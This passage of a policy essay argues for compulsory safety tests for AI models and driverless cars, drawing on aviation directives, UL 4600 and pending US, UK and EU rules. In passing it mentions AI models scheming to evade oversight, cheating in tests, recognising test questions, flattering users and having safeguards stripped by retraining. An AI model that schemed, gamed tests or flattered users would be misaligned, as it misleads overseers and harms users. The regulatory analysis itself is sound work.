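Only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. In August, the official online copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed section 72, the new offence covering image generators in England and Wales, as not yet in force.

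The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the November proposal but said that testing shouldn't be optional. If it is, developers who already take the problem seriously will volunteer, but those whose models most need testing will have no reason to. Permission to test does solve a real problem for responsible companies, and it had to come first because a government can't sensibly require a test that would be a crime, but neither point is a reason not to require testing once it is legal.

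A compulsory test would need an extremely strict pass mark. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 varied attempts without a failure. Software can run that many. If a single image is enough to fail the model, testers can stop there, so testing a bad model would produce very few images. The developer would also have to commit to fixing a model that fails before selling it.

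Downloadable models are harder to regulate through testing because anyone can remove their safeguards by retraining them, and some people retrain models for this purpose. A test before release would show whether the original model can produce the images and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but it couldn't cover the altered versions that criminals share. The government is relying on the criminal offence to deal with those.

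### A federal testing programme

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government the results of the safety tests they chose to run, but it set no pass mark. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different approach that September in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced, the bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

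The bill lists several kinds of "adverse AI incident" for the programme to study, including loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model deceives people to get around oversight. The list also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Engineers can test a single model for scheming, but no laboratory test will measure damage to the labour market, because that depends on how millions of people use many models.

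The bill's main attraction is that government staff would do the testing. They could withhold the test questions from developers, run the same test on every company's model and report the results in a comparable form. The Department of Energy already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, so it has experience testing dangerous things in private. A test can catch a narrow fix only if someone other than the developer controls its contents, but under the state laws only the developer has that control.

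The bill doesn't set a pass mark. A developer complies by taking part, and could apparently release a model that did badly. The programme would give companies reports on the risks it found and recommend ways for Congress to regulate advanced AI later. This makes it closer to a compulsory research programme than to an approval system like the FAA's. It may be right to run the tests first, because officials would be guessing at a pass mark until they had results from several models.

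Critics can also reasonably ask whether the department could hire enough evaluators and how long developers would wait for them. Collecting the weights of several companies' best models would create an attractive target for spies. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the developers' computers, but the developers might then be able to see or keep the test items. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

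### From an incident report to a new test

An FAA directive can follow from a single report, and it specifies exactly what operators must inspect. The closest equivalent in AI is the EU Code. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, in some cases within two days, as the law firm BCLP notes. If even one person has died, the limit is ten days. A suicide that a developer wouldn't have to report in California could therefore be reportable in Europe if there is reason to think the model contributed to it.

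A signatory must also repeat the full assessment, including the evaluations, if a serious incident or near miss gives it good reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the model's risks were acceptable. Incidents with similar models count too, so an incident at one developer could force a rival to test its own model again. In principle, this reaches further than an airworthiness directive, which covers only one type design.

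Under the Code, the developer first judges whether an incident undermines its conclusions, and it doesn't have to recreate the situation in which the failure happened. After a death that followed months of conversation, for example, a developer could rerun its usual short test conversations, get the usual good result and report that it had reassessed the model. Incident reports go to the AI Office, not to other developers, so a rival might not hear about the incident.

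The attorneys general made a smaller but more specific request. They want any company that detects sycophantic or delusional outputs to publicise the changes it makes to its training data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and "evaluation frameworks". A company that changed nothing would have to say so or stay silent, and either would be informative. But the company would decide what to change, and other companies wouldn't have to adopt the improved evaluation.

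In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. It would review plans for important systems, monitor them in use and investigate failures. Such a board would be good at working out what had gone wrong, but the NTSB can't make NHTSA adopt a test. Its 2015 request for high-speed braking tests shows how long regulators can take to act on a recommendation.

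Sean McGregor used aviation's incident databases as the starting point for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that he described in 2021. He argued that companies keep repeating one another's mistakes because the field has no shared record of them. Developers can search the database for failures that might affect their own products, but they don't have to, and McGregor doesn't specify when a group of similar incidents should lead to a required test. The database relies on public reports, so it is a poor guide to how common each failure is.

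In a 2022 paper on outside audits of algorithms, Deborah Raji and colleagues suggested a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide what to examine, though the auditor would still choose the tests. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose models, along with a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. That would close one of the gaps in the EU Code, because rivals would hear about a problem early. The proposal is about disclosure, and developers would largely decide for themselves what to do with the reports.

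None of these proposals specifies who turns a group of reports into a test, how soon they must do it, or which companies must pass it. AISI turned the July 2026 incident into a replay test within about three months, but no developer has to pass that test before releasing its next model.

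## How should a regulator choose which failures get a compulsory test?

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that driverless taxis had run over fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and blocked emergency vehicles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). NHTSA sent its letter about "a clear pattern" of such interference three years later.

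### The case for a mandate

Once a failure has recurred, a company can't plausibly call the next case a surprise. After Koopman's testimony, any developer could have built a test around a fire hose. But a developer that spends months on such a test may fall behind a rival that skips it. Koopman says financial and competitive pressure gives companies "a huge incentive to cut corners on safety", and that regulation would let them compete on equal terms. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that without regulation, life-saving technology is usually available only at an extra price. Firefighters can't buy this protection for themselves, because the technology has to be in other people's cars.

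A common test also lets people compare results. A developer that chooses its own test can nearly always find one on which its product does well. When Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent.

A compulsory test is also easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe. To prove a defect, NHTSA has to show that a risk is unreasonable, whereas it can prove that a car fails a braking standard by showing that the car hit the test target. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for 28 months before Tesla filed its recall, and Tesla still didn't accept the agency's analysis.

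Koopman also wants Congress to give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. That duty would cover failures nobody has listed, which a targeted test can't do. But a court would apply it only after someone was hurt, and the two sides would argue about what a careful driver would have done.

### Which objections survive

Carmakers argue that NHTSA's existing powers are enough. In May, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told the agency that its recall authority already lets it determine whether a driver-assistance feature works properly. The Alliance also asked it to stop requiring crash reports for Level 2 cars, partly because crash counts mean little without the number of cars or miles driven. The Alliance is right about mileage, but the obvious remedy is to collect it too. Without the crash reports, NHTSA would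 still have owners' complaints and other reports, as the Alliance says, but it would find recurring failures more slowly. Koopman also expects frequent software updates to overwhelm the recall system. A recall is a poor substitute for a test when several makers share a deadly failure, because it binds only one company.

Another complaint is that rules lag behind technology, though this is mostly a problem with rules that specify equipment. In *National AV Safety Forum*, a March 2026 speech, Morrison gave the example of the brake standard, which measures how far a car travels after someone presses a foot pedal. A robotaxi may not have a pedal, but a rule that a car must stop before it reaches a parked truck would still make sense. The objection is stronger for AI models, which may learn to recognise a test within a year or two, so a regulator would need the power to replace test questions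 without a full rulemaking.

Delay can also lead to deaths. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that the status quo may be at least as risky as adopting new technology. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain roads, and robotaxis would kill 60, five of them at emergency scenes (all invented figures). Keeping the robotaxis off those roads for a year to fix the emergency-scene failure would result in 40 more deaths, and the fix, which would prevent five deaths a year, would take eight years to make up for them. This is a good argument for letting a product that fails the test operate within limits, as the FAA does with aircraft that can't handle freezing drizzle. It's less persuasive when nobody knows whether the new product is safer overall.

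Carmakers have responded to a test with a narrow fix before, when they strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars*, an essay on Robohub, suggests that developers could make such fixes harder by putting every incident into a shared simulator and varying it. If one incident involved a driver cutting in, each new car would face the same manoeuvre with a gap of a centimetre, ten centimetres or a metre, and with different vehicles. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because whoever sets up the simulator may not think to vary the detail that matters.

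Small companies can fairly complain that fixed costs fall harder on them. If a test costs $500,000 per model (an invented figure), it adds $2.50 per car for a company that sells 200,000 cars and $1,000 per car for one that sells 500. A regulator can give small firms more time, as NHTSA does with emergency braking, or let them rely on a supplier's test results for a system they buy. An outright exemption is harder to justify, because the danger to a pedestrian in front of a car doesn't depend on how many of that model were sold.

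Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric*, explains why people shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety. A driving test works for a 16-year-old partly because the examiner can assume a 16-year-old's judgement. Nobody knows how to check for that judgement in software, and no set of tests can cover every situation. Koopman still thinks a road test should be part of the process, since a car that fails one is clearly not ready. The regulator can reduce, but not eliminate, buyers' misunderstanding by publishing what a car did, for example that it stopped for a parked vehicle from 50 mph in daylight, instead of calling it safe.

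The strongest objection to compulsory tests is that they take engineers away from looking for unknown hazards. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of this searching companies give up, but the loss grows with each required test. If each test took 5 percent of a company's testing budget, ten would take half. A regulator therefore has to be selective, even among failures that are real and serious.

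### Safety cases and UL 4600

The main alternative is to require a safety case that deals with every significant hazard. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for driverless vehicles, sets out what a safety case should contain. Work on it began after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

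The first edition of UL 4600, published in April 2020, has 281 pages. Each clause contains a requirement and a list of prompts, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tyre treads on a freshly paved road. Each prompt is classed as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman says developers only have to deal with the prompts that matter for their vehicle.

The developer might claim that its car stops for a stationary vehicle, such as a fire truck in the lane, at any speed up to 75 mph. It would then need evidence that the sensors confirm the truck from at least 210 feet away, that the software does not dismiss it as a road sign, and that the brakes respond in time. This evidence could come from track runs, simulations and records of real encounters. Ford would have had to explain what would stop a car using BlueCruise at highway speeds, where cruise control ignored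 stationary vehicles.

But UL 4600 doesn't cover BlueCruise, because the third edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), excludes risks that arise when a human supervises the driving. It therefore also excludes the Autopilot crashes that started NHTSA's investigation. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that Level 2 cars would matter more than robotaxis for at least the next decade and that regulation should include them.

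The standard also leaves developers a lot of freedom. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means. A developer claiming that its car perceives its surroundings well enough must at least report how often the car misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard doesn't specify how to run the tests behind those figures. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) counts the lack of road-test benchmarks and performance criteria as a limitation. The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman recommends an outside firm.

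A convincing safety case can also be wrong. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a broken bearing would not bring down an MD-11. An opening statement from a February 2026 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on experience in aviation to warn that safety cases need strong oversight. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in remarks published by Stanford CIS (2026) that the best proxy for the safety of driverless vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies behind them. If he is right, a regulator should want some evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company, such as results from a test the company didn't write.

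### A list of known failures inside the safety case

A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping a short list of recurring failure categories that every safety case must address, much as UL 4600 has mandatory prompts. For each category, the developer would report its result on the standard test and then argue that the product also handles conditions the test doesn't cover. The developer could skip a test only by showing that the product never encounters the situation being tested, as with a delivery robot that stays on the pavement. It would still have to look for hazards that aren't on the list. The third edition of UL 4600 describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to its lists.

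A bill in Congress would partly address recurring failures. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), the February text of the SELF DRIVE Act, proposes a safety case for each version of a driverless system. The maker would have to explain how the system detects and responds to emergency vehicles, emergency personnel and school buses. But the maker would choose its own acceptance criteria and would not have to describe how it learns from incidents. The bill does not cover Level 2 cars.

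Under the bill, NHTSA would see a company's safety case only if the agency asked for it, which is partly why Brooks calls the safety-case requirements "problematic" in Smart Cities Dive. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes a provision that would stop states from restricting vehicles whose maker had a compliant safety case. States could then be barred from restricting a vehicle even if no official had read its safety case. The February text lets NHTSA define the required abilities more precisely, so the agency could add a test to the item on emergency vehicles.

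A separate bill for driverless trucks comes closer to combining the two approaches. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), it would require a safety case showing that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. A committee that includes companies, unions, police and safety advocates would also recommend standards for evaluating a long list of driving abilities.

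### Six questions

A regulator with a file of incidents could decide which failures to put on the list by asking these questions:

1. How many independent incidents are there? Ten news stories about one crash count once. If investigators get the cause wrong 30 percent of the time (an invented figure), three separate investigations have less than a 3 percent chance of all being wrong. Three reports that repeat the same investigation still have a 30 percent chance.
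2. How severe is the harm? One well-investigated incident may be enough if the next could destroy an airliner. For minor harm, the regulator can wait for a pattern.
3. Do products from different makers share the mechanism? If only one design has the fault, a recall or directive is usually faster than a new standard.
4. Is there a valid test? A product known to have the fault should fail it, a product known to be free of the fault should pass, and two laboratories should get the same result.
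5. What would the test cost per product, including redesign and delay?
6. Do companies already have enough reason to fix the failure? They may not if customers can't see it, or if it mostly hurts other people.

The last two questions feed into a simple calculation. Let D be the number of deaths a year that the failure would cause if nobody fixed it, a the share that companies would prevent anyway, and b the share of the rest that the test would prevent. If V is the value the regulator places on preventing a death and C is the yearly cost of the rule, the test is worth requiring when

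D × (1 − a) × b × V > C

As an invented example, suppose the failure would kill 20 people a year, companies would prevent half of those deaths without a rule, and the test would prevent half of the rest. The test would then prevent five deaths a year, so at $10 million per death it is worth up to $50 million a year. If companies make narrow fixes and the test prevents only a quarter of the remaining deaths, it is worth up to $25 million. A real regulator would also count injuries and would be unsure what share of deaths companies would prevent without a rule. Writing the estimates down at least lets critics see which one they disagree with.

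The table applies the six questions to three failures.

| Question | Stopped vehicle at an emergency scene | MD-11 pylon bearing | Chatbot flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | Sixteen investigated Tesla crashes | Ten failures before the fatal crash | Measured in models from several developers |
| Severity | Deaths | Loss of the aircraft | Usually minor, sometimes grave |
| Shared mechanism | Partly; Ford's system also missed stopped cars | Only within one aircraft family | Yes |
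| Valid test | Yes for a vehicle in the lane, not yet for flares and cones | Yes, ultrasound and eddy currents | Yes for factual questions, less so for delusions |
| Cost per product | Track time, perhaps better sensors | Labour and time on the ground | Hours of computing, plus any retraining |
| Existing incentives | Weak; many victims aren't customers | Failed for 23 years | Perverse; users tend to like flattery |

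A stopped vehicle in the lane qualifies for a compulsory test with a pass mark. Until engineers agree on how early a car should slow down for flares and cones, the regulator could ask for an argument in the safety case instead.

The bearing needs a directive for the aircraft that have it. A separate test for every airliner would be wasteful, but the FAA could order other manufacturers to look for parts whose failure might also damage their backups, just as it ordered manufacturers to look for ignition sources in fuel tanks.

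Whether a regulator should require a test for flattery depends on the form the flattery takes. Testers can already count how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure, so a regulator could require that test now. Encouraging delusions does more harm but is harder to score. For delusions, the regulator could start with clear cases, such as a chatbot assuring an obviously delusional user that he is thinking clearly, and publish the results for a year or two before setting a pass mark.

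### Designing the test

Developers need to know what the law requires, but not exactly which scenes they will face. The regulator can publish the pass mark and the range of conditions, then draw the actual conditions at random on the day of the test. For example, a car might always fail in 28 of the 280 combinations of speed, angle and flashing pattern for a parked fire truck, and pass in the rest. It would have about an 11 percent chance of passing all 20 runs in a random draw, and about a 1 percent chance of passing all 40 in a larger one. If its maker knew the 20 runs in advance, it could fix the failures in those and ignore the others.

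US law requires car safety tests to be objective, which limits how much of a test the regulator, NHTSA, can keep secret. Publishing a range and drawing the test value from it at random should meet that requirement, since NHTSA already chooses test speeds this way. AI testers need more secrecy because a developer can train a model on the test questions. They could publish a description and a few examples, keep the other questions private, and retire any that leak.

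A developer can run most of the tests itself, provided it doesn't know which ones an outside tester will repeat. The outside tester should report to the regulator, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the tester. Otherwise testers may compete for work by being lenient.

Disclosure without a pass mark makes sense when nobody knows what good products can achieve. A safety engineer at the University of York notes that pass marks for automated driving are hard to define because no one has specified the right behaviour for every condition. But disclosure works mostly by influencing what customers buy, so it is weak when customers don't bear the harm or when, as with flattery, they like the fault. In those cases, the regulator should say from the start when it will use the published results to set a pass mark.

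After an update, the developer should rerun the tests for any behaviour the change might affect. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a more general change to its software, so a developer can't rely on the release notes to work out which behaviours are unaffected. A sensible compromise would be to run short automated tests of every listed failure for every release, and full track tests occasionally. The regulator should let an urgent safety fix go out first and collect the test results afterwards, because a delay would keep vehicles with the known fault on the road.

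The regulator could protect the search for unknown hazards by requiring developers to reserve part of their testing budget, perhaps a fifth at first, for open-ended testing. It could raise the share if many serious incidents were of new kinds. Developers should also have to report what they find, because counting hours alone would reward them for looking busy. But they will search less thoroughly if every fault they report before release brings a penalty.

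Every test should have a review date. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, another bill in Congress, would make NHTSA review its standards every four years, according to the law firm Covington's technology blog, Inside Global Tech (2026). Automatic repeal would be riskier, because NHTSA has missed many of its deadlines and a useful test could lapse just because the agency was late. A run of clean results isn't enough reason to repeal a test. The regulator could first replace the universal requirement with spot checks of new products for a few years, and restore it if failures reappeared.

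### Who can impose a test, and how long it takes

NHTSA can already require a test for new cars by issuing a safety standard, without a new law for each failure. Morrison said in March that the agency was working on minimum standards for the competence of driverless systems. He also said that no government had yet written truly objective requirements that would meet the US legal criteria. A targeted test is an easier place to start because engineers can measure whether a car touched a parked truck without first deciding how safe a driverless car must be overall.

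The agency hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The emergency braking rule was finished 30 months after Congress ordered it, and carmakers then had more than five years to comply. At that pace, a rule begun in July 2026 would be finished in January 2029, just as the term ends, and carmakers would have to comply in 2034. The braking rule also had a head start, because NHTSA had been testing emergency braking for its ratings for years.

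A 2025 executive order may slow rulemaking further. Inside Global Tech reports that it requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. If NHTSA had to find all ten itself, the 14 rules it published in June to remove obsolete text would allow only one new standard. NHTSA might save time by adapting the global regulation for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum approved in June with US support, but it would still have to complete its own rulemaking.

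Congress could set a deadline. The February text of the SELF DRIVE Act gives NHTSA until September 2027 to require safety cases, but Peters and colleagues report that the committee in charge had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill by June. The truck provisions are part of a larger transport bill. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) urges Congress to start over on that larger bill next year.

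NHTSA has a quicker option for robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Their makers often need an exemption from existing standards, which NHTSA can grant only if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. NHTSA could ask for emergency-scene test results as part of that decision. This wouldn't cover Level 2 cars or robotaxis built from ordinary models, but it could produce the first comparable results years before a standard takes effect.

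The FAA can order inspections of an existing aircraft design within days, but it took 20 years to add freezing drizzle to the tests for new designs. For AI, the EU's AI Office could run a common test under its existing powers. No US agency appears to have clear authority to make a chatbot pass a test before release, so Congress or a state legislature would have to grant it. Until then, a state attorney general could seek a testing commitment in a settlement.
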